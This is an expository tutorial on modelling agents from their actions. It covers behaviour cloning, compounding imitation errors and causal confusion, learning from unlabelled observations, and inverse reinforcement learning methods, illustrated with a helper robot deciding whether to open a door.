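# Modelling Agents from Their Actions: Behaviour Cloning, Reward Recovery and Behaviour Embeddings

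## What it means to model another agent

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with predicting what another agent will do from a record of what it has done. The other agent can be a person, a robot or a program. A self-driving car joining a motorway needs to predict whether the driver already in the lane will brake, and a poker program can win a good deal from an opponent who folds too often if it keeps track of their folds. The oldest method comes from early game theory. In "fictitious play", which the mathematician George Brown described in 1951, each player counts how often the other has made each move and takes those frequencies to be the other's strategy.

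*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, defines a model broadly as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the agent. The prediction is often the agent's next action, but it can also be a goal or a label such as "aggressive". Much of the early work concerned games like chess, so people still speak of "opponent modelling" even when the agents are not opponents. Researchers who want machines to learn from demonstrations call the observed agent the "expert", regardless of its skill. More neutral terms are *modelled agent*, for the one whose behaviour an observer records, and *acting agent*, for the one that uses the resulting model to choose its own actions. A modelled agent that acts in the same environment as the acting agent is its *partner*, even if the two compete.

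Suppose a helper robot works in an office building where a woman walks through several rooms each morning to reach her destination, which on some days is the archive. A heavy door blocks the direct route to the archive, and when it is shut she has to go round by the corridor. The robot can open the door for her, but this takes it away from other work, and the effort is wasted if she is going to the kitchen. She doesn't announce her destination, so the robot has to predict it from what it has seen of her on other mornings, and perhaps from her first few steps today. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, built a small computer version of this problem, in which a helper decides whether to open a shortcut in a wall.

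### States, actions and rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from numerical feedback. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out this vocabulary in full. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the woman is standing and whether the door is open. Ideally it contains everything about the present that affects what happens next. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, such as taking a step north or standing still. The *environment dynamics* are the rules, possibly random, that lead from a state and an action to the next state. For instance, if the woman walks into a shut door, she stays where she was.

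A *policy*, usually written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Some policies put all the probability on one action, and others spread it over several. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, for example one morning's walk from the entrance to the archive. An observer sees only trajectories and has to estimate the policy that produced them.

A *reward function* R(s, a) attaches a number to each action in each state. The *return* is the total of these numbers along a trajectory:

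r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a small value makes distant rewards count for little. Suppose that each step costs the woman 1 and that reaching the archive is worth 20, with no discounting (γ = 1). If the way round takes twelve steps and the way through the door takes five, her return is 8 with the door shut and 15 with it open. Nobody hands her these points, of course. For a program that somebody trained by reinforcement learning, a reward function really exists somewhere in the training code, but for a person it is the observer's hypothesis about what she seems to be after.

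Suppose the helper counts her return as its own and loses 3 by opening the door. With the same numbers, an open door raises her return by 7 if she is going to the archive and by nothing if she isn't. The helper should therefore open the door if the probability that she is going to the archive is above 3/7, or about 43%, but it doesn't know that probability.

### Two routes from a record to a prediction

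One approach is to learn directly how she acts. In *behaviour cloning*, the observer collects pairs of states and actions from the recorded trajectories and fits a policy to them by supervised learning, much as a program learns to label photographs from labelled examples. The result is an estimate of π(a | s), something like "at the end of the corridor she nearly always turns left". It does not represent why she turns left, and it treats her habits and mistakes the same way as her sensible choices. More generally, a *behaviour model* is any learned predictor of actions that does not use a reward function, and cloning is the simplest way to get one.

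The other route is to model what she seems to want. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Later methods are still called *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, but often relax the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. The observer looks for a reward function that would make the recorded walks reasonable, and more than one usually fits. To predict her next step from a reward such as "she wants to reach the archive and dislikes walking", the observer still has to work out which actions would serve that reward. That takes knowledge of the environment dynamics and an assumption about how reliably she picks the better option.

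Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's example routes. Cloning might teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that recovers the expert's preferences might learn to favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can apply those preferences anywhere. In the office building, if all the recordings come from mornings when the door was shut, they don't show what the woman does when it is open, which is what the helper needs to know. Recovering her reward lets the helper predict this, but the prediction is only as good as the guess about her reward.

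Researchers use the terms differently. Gammelli and colleagues use "imitation learning" for both routes, whereas Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior*, use it only for the direct one and contrast it with IRL, which first estimates the feedback behind the behaviour. The model's internal form can also vary under either route. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, point out that a familiar script ("wait for the green light, then go") is enough to predict what happens at a crosswalk, without knowing a pedestrian's destination or beliefs. They consider both cloning and IRL too brittle and think they need too much data, so they represent other agents as short computer programs instead. Under the definitions here, such a program is still a behaviour model because it produces actions from observations without using a reward function.

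### Why one policy for everybody is not enough

Suppose the building has forty regular visitors instead of one woman. Half of them go to the archive every morning and half go to the kitchen, and the observer fits a single policy to all their walks. If the state doesn't include who is walking, the fitted policy gives the next visitor an even chance of either destination. This is correct for the group as a whole but badly wrong for any particular visitor, who goes to the same place every morning.

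The helper is also worse off. An even chance is above 43%, so it opens the door for everybody and gains an average of 0.5 per visitor (half of 7, minus 3). A helper that could tell the two groups apart would open the door only for the archive-goers, gaining 4 on each of them and nothing on the rest, for an average of 2 per visitor.

Training a separate policy for each visitor would solve this for people with a long record, but each of the forty policies would have to learn separately that people don't walk through walls. It wouldn't help with a newcomer, who has no record to learn from. The usual compromise is a *behaviour embedding*, a short list of numbers that summarises how an agent has behaved. One network, the *encoder*, turns the agent's past trajectories into this list, usually written z. A second network, shared by everybody, predicts actions from the state and z together, so that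 π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, z). The shared network learns what people have in common, and z has room only for how each person differs.

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) explicitly separate knowledge of agents in general from knowledge of a particular agent. Their observer network's learned weights hold what all the training agents have in common, which they call a "general theory of mind", and the network forms an "agent embedding" for each new agent it observes. They compare these to a prior and a posterior in statistics, which are what one expects before and after seeing evidence. In their simplest experiment, each agent had fixed probabilities for five moves on a small grid. One agent might nearly always step left and another nearly always up, and the observer summarised each of them in two numbers. With no past episodes of an agent, the observer could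 only predict from the population as a whole.

The numbers in z are unlabelled. Training makes them useful for whatever the second network has to predict, so they may reflect a destination, a habit, a walking pace or some unnamed mixture. An embedding therefore doesn't belong to either route. The acting agent can also take z as an extra input to its own policy, the *downstream policy*, without explicitly forecasting the partner's steps.

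### Predicting, imitating and responding

People interact successfully without knowing anything about the state of each other's neurons. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a model of an agent should be judged by how much it helps with tasks such as prediction and planning, rather than by how closely it matches the agent's internal mechanism. But tasks differ in what they require of a model, and much of the confusion in comparing methods comes from treating three different tasks as one.

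Prediction is the most literal way to model an agent. A model predicts well if it gives high probability to what the agent actually does, including mistakes. If the woman always tries a locked cupboard before going for the key, a good forecast includes the wasted trip. The model doesn't have to be able to perform the behaviour, and it may use information the agent lacks, such as the fact that the cupboard is locked. It can also predict at whatever level of detail is useful, such as which room she ends up in. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists taxi routes and pedestrian movements among the things researchers have tried to forecast by inferring rewards.

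Imitation means doing the task oneself. The best-known case in Arora and Doshi's survey is a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers used recordings to infer an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of the flight, then trained the helicopter on the inferred reward until it could perform advanced manoeuvres. An ideal imitator would leave out the expert's slips. The imitator may also have a different body and be unable to perform some of the recorded actions. A wrong turn by an imitating robot puts it somewhere new, whereas a wrong forecast doesn't change where the person being observed walks.

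The helper at the door, a poker player and a merging car all have to respond well to another agent. Success is measured by the acting agent's own return, and most details of the partner's conduct don't affect it. One model might assign a 50% probability to the partner heading for the archive, and another 95%. If the true probability is 95%, the second model is a far better predictor, yet both lead the helper to open the door. Conversely, a model might predict every step of the walk correctly except the turn towards the archive, and so score very well on average but be useless to the helper. Arora and Doshi make the same criticism of judging a learned policy by how often it agrees with the true one, since a disagreement in a single state can decide whether the task succeeds.

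An agent can sometimes choose its actions without modelling the other agent. Albrecht and Stone describe how classic chess programs choose their moves against a worst-case opponent who makes no mistakes. This is safe, but it misses possible gains when the real opponent has weaknesses that a model could reveal.

Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, measured matching and responding separately. They gave language models recordings of a hidden program playing a game, let them set up further matches against it, and asked them to write code that plays the same way. The matching score was the average distance between the reconstruction's actions and the original's in the same states, with credit for near misses. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips where the original bets 100 counts as much closer than folding. Twelve language models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance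 between a simple starter program and the target.

For the second measurement, a language model wrote a strategy to beat the hidden program in four of the five games. It was given the rules alone, the reconstructed code or the program's true source code. All five language models tested won more often with the reconstruction than without it, and more often still with the true code. So a reconstruction that is wrong about a fair share of actions can still be useful. It helped the weaker players most, because the stronger ones found good counter-strategies by playing. However, the hidden programs never adapted to being watched or beaten, as a person might.

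### Ten visits to a fork

A smaller example than the office building shows what an observer can and can't learn from a record of actions. Suppose an observer sees an agent reach the same fork ten times, going left seven times and right three times. Each branch leads straight to a room where the walk ends, so the turn is the agent's only choice. The ten situations look identical to the observer.

Very different agents could have left this record. One might choose at random, with a bias to the left. Another might prefer the room on the left but sometimes go right by mistake. A third might follow a strict rule that depends on something the observer doesn't record, such as going right whenever it is carrying post. The ten visits might even come from two agents that the observer can't tell apart, each always turning the same way. A count also leaves out the order of the turns, which matters because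 if the three right turns came last, the agent's behaviour may have changed.

Several of these readings lead to nearly the same forecast for the eleventh visit. The forecasts differ once somebody blocks the left branch halfway along, or moves what was in the left-hand room to the right-hand one, or the observer learns to notice the post.

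## Fitting a model to observed actions

Behaviour cloning is a way for a machine to learn from a record of actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces it to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. It is still a standard way to train robot arms, and language models learn to predict the next word of a text by essentially the same procedure.

The observer first records n trajectories, such as a thousand morning walks. Each trajectory has H steps, where H is the *horizon*, and each step yields one state–action pair.

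The observer then has to choose the policy's inputs, which can be the current state alone or the history so far. When the woman is halfway down the corridor, her position may not reveal where she is going, but the way she came might. Whatever the observer leaves out looks like randomness in the fitted policy, as the unrecorded post did at the fork.

The third choice is the *policy class* Π, the set of policies to search when fitting the model. A table with one row per state can represent any habit exactly, but it can't predict actions in states missing from the record. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so what it learns in one corridor carries over to similar ones.

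The fit itself minimises the *log loss*, the average of −log π(a | s) over all N recorded pairs:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. An action to which the policy gave probability 1 has a loss of 0, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats. Minimising this loss selects the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. The environment dynamics also affect the probability of a whole trajectory, but they contribute the same factor for every policy, so they don't change which policy minimises the loss. The observer can therefore fit the policy without knowing how the environment works.

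Finally, the observer computes the loss on trajectories held out from the fit. These should be whole trajectories rather than scattered steps, because neighbouring steps in a trajectory are so alike that a policy could score well by memorising the steps it was fitted to.

### The fork, fitted

At the fork, the agent went left seven times and right three times, and all ten situations looked the same. The policy then has one free number, the probability p of going left, and the loss is

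L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is zero at p = 0.7, so the fitted policy gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3. Its mean loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or about 0.61 nats. A coin flip would have a mean loss of 0.69. A policy that gave left a probability of 0.9 would do worse than the coin flip, with a mean loss of 0.76, because its loss on each of the three right turns would be 2.3 nats. A policy certain of left would have an infinite loss.

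No policy whose only input is the fork can achieve a loss below 0.61 on this record. If carrying post explains the right turns, adding the post to the inputs can reduce the loss to zero, but if the agent chooses at random, no extra input will help on new visits. Ten visits are also very little data. If the next ten split evenly, the fitted policy will have a loss of 0.78 on them, which is worse than the coin flip's.

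### Errors that compound

An observer who predicts one step at a time can make each prediction from the woman's actual position. When a robot imitates her, or the helper simulates the rest of her walk, the model has to run on its own, and each predicted action determines the state from which it makes the next prediction. A single mistake can then lead to a state that the record doesn't cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

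Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the expected number of mistakes over H steps can reach H²ε, because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

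Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen. A model predicts each item of a binary sequence from the previous item, and is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it runs on its own predictions for 100 items, their formula gives about 29 mistakes, because after one error every prediction is wrong until a second error corrects it.

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner runs its current policy, the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner adds these answers to its data and fits again. If u is the most return that can be lost through one mistake when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the total lost return grows with uHε. This is a large improvement when the expert can recover quickly, but it doesn't help if a single mistake is fatal. DAgger also needs an expert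 who will answer its queries. A partner that is a program may do so, but the woman in the office is unlikely to say what she would do in a cupboard she never enters.

### What changes with log loss

For more than a decade, many researchers took the H² bound as evidence that cloning is inherently worse than methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the analysis. Their measure is lost return, meaning the expert's expected return minus the clone's. Let R be the largest possible return, |Π| the number of policies in the class, and δ the accepted probability that an unlucky sample breaks the guarantee. Leaving out constants, the older bound on lost return is

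R × H × log(|Π|/δ) / n

and the new one, for cloning with log loss, is

R × log(|Π|/δ) / n

Suppose there are H = 100 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so R = 100. Let log(|Π|/δ) = 10, as it would be for about 220 policies and a 1% risk of failure. With 1,000 trajectories, the old bound is 100 × 100 × 10 / 1,000 = 100, which guarantees nothing because 100 is the maximum possible return. The new bound is 100 × 10 / 1,000 = 1, or about 8.6 with the constants restored, which is still informative.

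The proof uses the probability that the clone departs from a deterministic expert anywhere in a run, instead of the error at each step. The clone and the expert visit the same states until the first departure, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. A run with a departure loses at most R. The older argument started from the average error per step. An error rate of ε per step allows departures in up to a fraction Hε of runs, which is why the older bound had an extra factor of H.

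This result depends on three conditions. First, the expert must be deterministic. For a stochastic expert, such as one that turns left 70% of the time, the worst-case bound is R × √(log(|Π|/δ)/n), which is 10 in the example rather than 1. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, even one that can query the expert. Second, the policy must share its parameters across time steps, as a single network does. Using a separate policy for each step makes log |Π| grow in proportion to H, which brings back the factor of H. Third, the policy class must contain the expert's true policy, which nobody can check when the modelled agent is a person.

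Foster and colleagues designed their experiments to meet these conditions. For two tasks, they gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, started it from random weights and made the expert deterministic. The tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints, and the Atari shooting game BeamRider. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed the same. In Walker2d the lost return hardly depended on the horizon, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, possibly because longer runs contain more data.

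Two other tasks gave different results. When the imitator had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, it lost more return on longer strings. In a simple driving game, lost return rose slightly with distance. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the experts, which need more complex networks for longer tasks, so the policy class must grow too. Their evidence is the size of the network's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, which rose steeply for the bracket task but only a little for the driving game.

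The argument above does not help when actions are continuous, because a predicted steering angle will almost never exactly match the expert's, so the chance of some departure in every run is close to 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even though the system is stable and the expert is also smooth and deterministic. In a simulation of one such problem, the system eventually strayed less with no control at all than under any of the learned policies. These are worst cases, and the effect does not appear in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time reduced the error, and they proved that plain cloning works if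 the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

### When it still helps to ask the expert

Querying the expert brings no general advantage if all of Foster and colleagues' conditions hold. But it often helps in practice, and recent work has tried to explain why by examining the conditions that fail.

Noisy demonstrations may be one reason to query the expert rather than learn only from recordings. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step. The learner aims to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. Long demonstrations without random actions are rare; with η = 0.2, only about one in a thousand 31-step runs has none. The paper proves that the data needed to learn from recordings alone can grow exponentially with the horizon, whereas a learner that queries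 the same noisy expert in the states it reaches itself needs only a polynomial amount.

They tested this on a small language model that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. When the expert was clean, cloning learned fastest. When the expert was noisy, their interactive method reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and two standard interactive methods learned nothing from more than a million interactions. The exponential difficulty arises only for an imitator meant to leave out the expert's mistakes, not for a model that only predicts the expert's actions.

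Another failure occurs when the learner is too small to represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that log loss again amplifies error with the horizon when the learner's policy class doesn't contain the true policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found a way to avoid this. Their learner queries the expert but only has to represent the expert's *value function*, the expected return after each action, which can be much simpler than the policy. They tested this in four simulated control tasks, where the expert's network had 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger matched the expert well with networks of the same size but got worse as the learner shrank, while the value-based method still performed well with two units per layer.

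However, that method is of little use for forecasting an agent's actions, because it can produce behaviour that is as successful as the expert's but different from it. In one test environment, its lost return fell quickly while its trajectories stayed as far from the expert's as before.

An expert may also know more than the learner. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared experts in a planning problem and found that interactive data collection mattered most when the expert had full information about the future.

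### Shortcuts in the record

More inputs can make a cloned policy worse. de Haan and colleagues describe a driving model whose input shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake. A model trained without the dashboard view has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well. This failure, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it, is called *causal confusion*.

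Models that are given a person's past actions often predict well but act badly. People mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. Suppose a woman walks 20 steps to an archive and turns once on the way. A model that simply repeats her previous step correctly predicts 18 of the 19 steps after the first, or 95%. When the model runs on its own, it never makes the turn, so it misses the archive.

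de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in the video game Pong by printing the previous action on the screen. The policy that could see it had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations and scored fewer points in play. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. With access to the car's past positions, the policy predicted held-out driving better, but it covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

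Such a shortcut does no harm while the observer only watches, because the correlation also holds in new recordings. It causes errors when the agent using the model intervenes. Suppose a porter used to open the heavy door in the office building whenever he knew that the woman was going to the archive. In the recordings, she then goes to the archive every time the door is open. A helper that uses the cloned model to predict what she would do if the helper opened the door will predict that she goes to the archive, even on mornings when she wants to go to the kitchen.

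De Haan and colleagues propose solving the problem by training one network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then finding the right subset by querying the expert or trying the policies out. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state instead, which requires no queries. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with copying the previous action, and its method needs only recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out that each version of the problem has so far needed its own fix or expensive queries to the expert, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another version.

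Methods that make a policy robust to unfamiliar states don't correct the error in the porter's building, where the recorded relation between inputs and actions is wrong. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that these methods change which states count in the loss but leave that relation unchanged.

### Averaging over distinct strategies

Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of the corridor, and half of the recorded walkers pass it 30 degrees to the left and half 30 degrees to the right. A model that outputs one angle and minimises the squared error will output the mean, zero, which leads straight into the pillar. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that log loss doesn't help if the policy can only be a single bell curve, since the best bell curve is also centred on the mean. The fork example avoided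 this problem because left and right were separate options, each with its own probability.

The remedy is a model class that can assign high probability to several different actions at once. The model can sort actions into bins, or it can turn random noise into actions through a learned transformation, as diffusion models do. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, report that a model of this kind succeeded 83.3% of the time on an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre, against 6.7% for squared-error regression.

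It isn't always needed, though. Datres and colleagues found few distinct strategies in standard simulated robot benchmarks, and plain regression remained competitive there. Recordings of many people in a building probably contain more strategies.

### Looking further ahead than one step

A policy can give the correct probability for each action and still give the wrong probability for a sequence of actions. Suppose seven visitors in ten always turn left at the fork and the other three always turn right. For a visitor picked at random, the correct forecast for any one turn is a 70% chance of left. But a policy whose only input is the fork treats each visit as independent, so it gives five left turns in a row a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, when the true figure is 70%.

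The held-out loss may not reveal problems of this kind. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison of six learning methods on eight robot manipulation tasks in which a low held-out loss did not guarantee success at the task. But Foster and colleagues found that in Walker2d the held-out log loss tracked the clone's return closely. With squared error the link was weaker, and policies with about the same loss had quite different returns. How far the held-out loss can be trusted therefore depends on the loss function and the task.

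A more direct test is to run the model from the start of a held-out trajectory and compare where it ends up with where the agent ended up. Unlike fitting, this requires a simulator or a model of the environment dynamics. For the helper at the door, the comparison can be quite coarse, since it only needs to show whether the simulated walks reach the archive as often as the real ones.

### When nobody recorded the actions

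A camera in the corridor records people's positions, not their actions. The action is often easy to work out, because someone who is now one square further north presumably stepped north. But the camera records the same positions whether a woman stands still or pushes against a shut door.

If some recordings include actions, the observer can use them to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two successive states and predicts the action between them. The observer then labels the remaining recordings with this model and applies behaviour cloning as usual. Gao and colleagues describe researchers labelling a large collection of Minecraft videos this way, using a model trained on a smaller set of games with recorded key presses.

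When very few actions are labelled, the observer can train a network to learn its own code for them. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation* (2026) describes the usual method. One network compresses each pair of successive states into a short code, and a second reconstructs the later state from the earlier one and the code. Because the second network is given the earlier state, the code only needs to contain what changed. A policy then learns to predict the code from the current state, and a handful of labelled examples is enough to translate codes into real actions.

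The code may also describe changes unrelated to the agent, such as a second person crossing the corridor. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) identifies this leakage as a drawback of the standard method. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) uses the demonstrator's identity to infer the actions. If who is walking affects the next state only through the action, differences between people in the same situation help to separate each action's effect from how often each person chooses it.

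Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, go further and assume that the observer doesn't even know which moving thing is the agent. Their system starts from a program that has already learned to act in a similar world, and uses it as a first guess about how agents behave. For each possible action a, the system predicts the next state and weights this prediction by the probability P(a) that the agent would choose a:

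p(s′ | s) = Σ P(a) q(s′ | s, a)

Here s′ is the next state and q is a learned model of what each action does. Training adjusts all the parts until the weighted sum matches the observed changes. One penalty keeps the networks close to those of the starting program, and another discourages spreading probability over many actions.

In the experiment, the starting program had learned to collect food on a 15 × 15 grid. The system then had to model an agent heading for an edge of the grid while a decoy wandered at random. After 35 episodes, its imitation earned far more reward than a random walk and almost as much as the real agent. It had evidently learned the agent's policy rather than the decoy's.

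The demonstration was small, with one agent, one decoy and a starting program that Kuhn and colleagues chose because it resembled the target. They measured the reward that the imitation earned but did not report how well it predicted the agent's individual steps. The penalty on spread-out probabilities also suits an agent that consistently makes the same choice in the same situation. It would push the fit for the agent at the fork away from 0.7 and 0.3 and towards always turning left.

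## Recovering a reward function from the same observations

Unlike behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires the environment dynamics and an assumption about how an agent's rewards lead to its actions. The literature usually calls this assumption a "behavioural model", but that is easy to confuse with a behaviour model, which uses no reward, so *choice rule* is a clearer name.

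Most IRL methods go round the same loop:

1. Fix a choice rule, a discount factor and the environment dynamics.
2. Propose a reward function, often a weighted sum of a few features such as "took a step" and "reached the archive".
3. Work out how an agent with that reward would act under the choice rule.
4. Compare this behaviour with the recorded actions.
5. Adjust the reward to reduce the mismatch, and go back to step 3.

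*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that most current algorithms model the agent with one of three choice rules. An *optimal* agent always takes an action with the highest value Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly afterwards. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). It chooses at random when the rationality coefficient β is 0 and gets close to optimal when β is large. A *soft-optimal* agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by α, and accounts for its own future randomness when it plans.

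### The fork under each choice rule

The agent at the fork went left seven times and right three times. If it is optimal, the two rooms must be worth exactly the same to it, because it chose each at least once. A record of three lefts and seven rights would lead to the same conclusion.

If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the proportions matter. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β(Q_left − Q_right)), so

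β(Q_left − Q_right) = log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

With β = 1, the left-hand room is worth 0.85 more than the right-hand one. With β = 10 the difference is 0.085, and with β = 0.1 it is 8.5. More visits would let us estimate the product, 0.85, more precisely, but would never separate β from the difference in reward, because an agent with a strong preference who chooses carelessly leaves the same record as one with a weak preference who chooses carefully.

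The soft-optimal rule gives the same answer here, with 1/α in place of β, because the walk ends after one choice. The two rules differ when more choices follow. Suppose the left branch leads to one room worth 1, and the right branch leads to a landing with two rooms worth 0.9 each. An optimal agent goes left. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes left 52% of the time. A soft-optimal agent with α = 1 values the landing at 0.9 + log 2 ≈ 1.59 because it will have a choice there, so it goes right 64% of the time.

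Skalse and Abate give an example in favour of this, though it may look perverse. A traveller can take a direct train, or a slightly faster route with several changes that takes longer if they miss a connection. A traveller who knows they make mistakes may well choose the direct train.

### The widest margin

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the agent acts optimally. A reward function is then consistent with the observations if the agent's action in each state has at least as high an expected return as every alternative. For a known policy, these conditions are linear in the reward and so easy to handle, but a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them because it makes every action optimal.

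Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward that separates the agent's action a* most clearly from the next best one, with a penalty on large rewards:

maximise Σ [Q(s, a*) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|

Both sums run over the states, the maximum is over the actions other than a*, and no reward may exceed a fixed size. Standard linear programming solves this problem quickly. When the observer has only trajectories, another version of the algorithm compares the agent's estimated return with the returns of other policies. It finds the best policy for the current reward function, adds that policy to the comparison set and fits the reward function again.

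Suppose an agent always goes left at the fork, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. If the penalty weight λ is below 1, the recovered rewards are 1 for the left-hand room and −1 for the right-hand room. If λ is above 1, both are 0. The limits and the penalty set the sizes of the rewards, and the agent's behaviour determines only which room gets the higher one.

### Matching averages with the most random policy

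Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008 onwards, can handle an agent that doesn't always do the same thing. The observer chooses some features and averages their totals over the recorded trajectories. Many policies would reproduce those averages, and the method picks the one whose actions are most random:

maximise E[Σ −log π(aₜ | sₜ)] subject to E[Σ f(sₜ, aₜ)] = the recorded average

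Here f is the list of features and the sums run over the steps of a trajectory. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a reason to prefer the most random distribution that matches the data. That distribution has the lowest expected log loss if an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that match.

The solution is a soft-optimal policy whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. To find the weights, the observer raises the weight of any feature that the current policy produces less often than the record shows, and lowers the weight of any that it produces more often. If the only feature at the fork is "went left" and its weight starts at 0, the policy goes left half the time, which is 0.2 below the recorded frequency. Adding this shortfall to the weight makes it 0.2 and raises the probability of going left to 0.55. The next round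 gives a weight of 0.35 and a probability of 0.59. The weight eventually settles at 0.85, the same number as before, because setting α = 1 fixes the scale.

Causal entropy measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent knew at the time. The original 2008 method used the randomness of whole trajectories, including the environment's randomness. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, this gives a policy a bonus for heading to places with unpredictable outcomes, such as an icy yard. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two methods are identical when the dynamics are deterministic.

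The maximum entropy objective is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adapts it to long-run average reward and justifies it the same way, as giving the least biased explanation of the data.

### A probability for every reward

Since many rewards fit, an observer can keep them all and give each a probability. This is the approach of Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They start from a prior P(R) over reward functions and assume Boltzmann choice. Bayes' rule then gives

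P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(βQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σ exp(βQ*(sᵢ, a; R))]

The product runs over the recorded steps and the sum over the actions available at each step.

The helper in the office building can use this rule directly. Suppose a visitor is in a corridor with the archive at one end and the kitchen at the other, and she can only step towards one or the other. Each step has a reward of −1, so a step the wrong way lowers her total reward by 2, because she has to walk back. With β = 1, she steps the right way with probability 0.88. Suppose the helper starts with a 10% probability that she wants the archive. After one step towards the archive, the probability is 45%, just above the 43% at which opening the door becomes worthwhile. The decision also depends on β. With β = 0.5, one step raises the probability only to 23%, and the helper has to wait for another step.

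The prior can include existing knowledge about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero when most states are unimportant, and one with peaks at both ends of the reward range when a few states are goals. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs, which returns the most probable reward function under a near-zero prior when the agent is optimal and its policy is fully known.

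Somebody who wants to act on the agent's behalf can use the average of all the rewards, weighted by probability. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for this average loses the least return in expectation. A forecaster instead needs to predict the agent's behaviour under each reward separately and average the predictions. If the visitor is equally likely to want the archive or the kitchen, using the average reward would lead the forecaster to predict that she will go to the nearer one, when she is equally likely to go to either.

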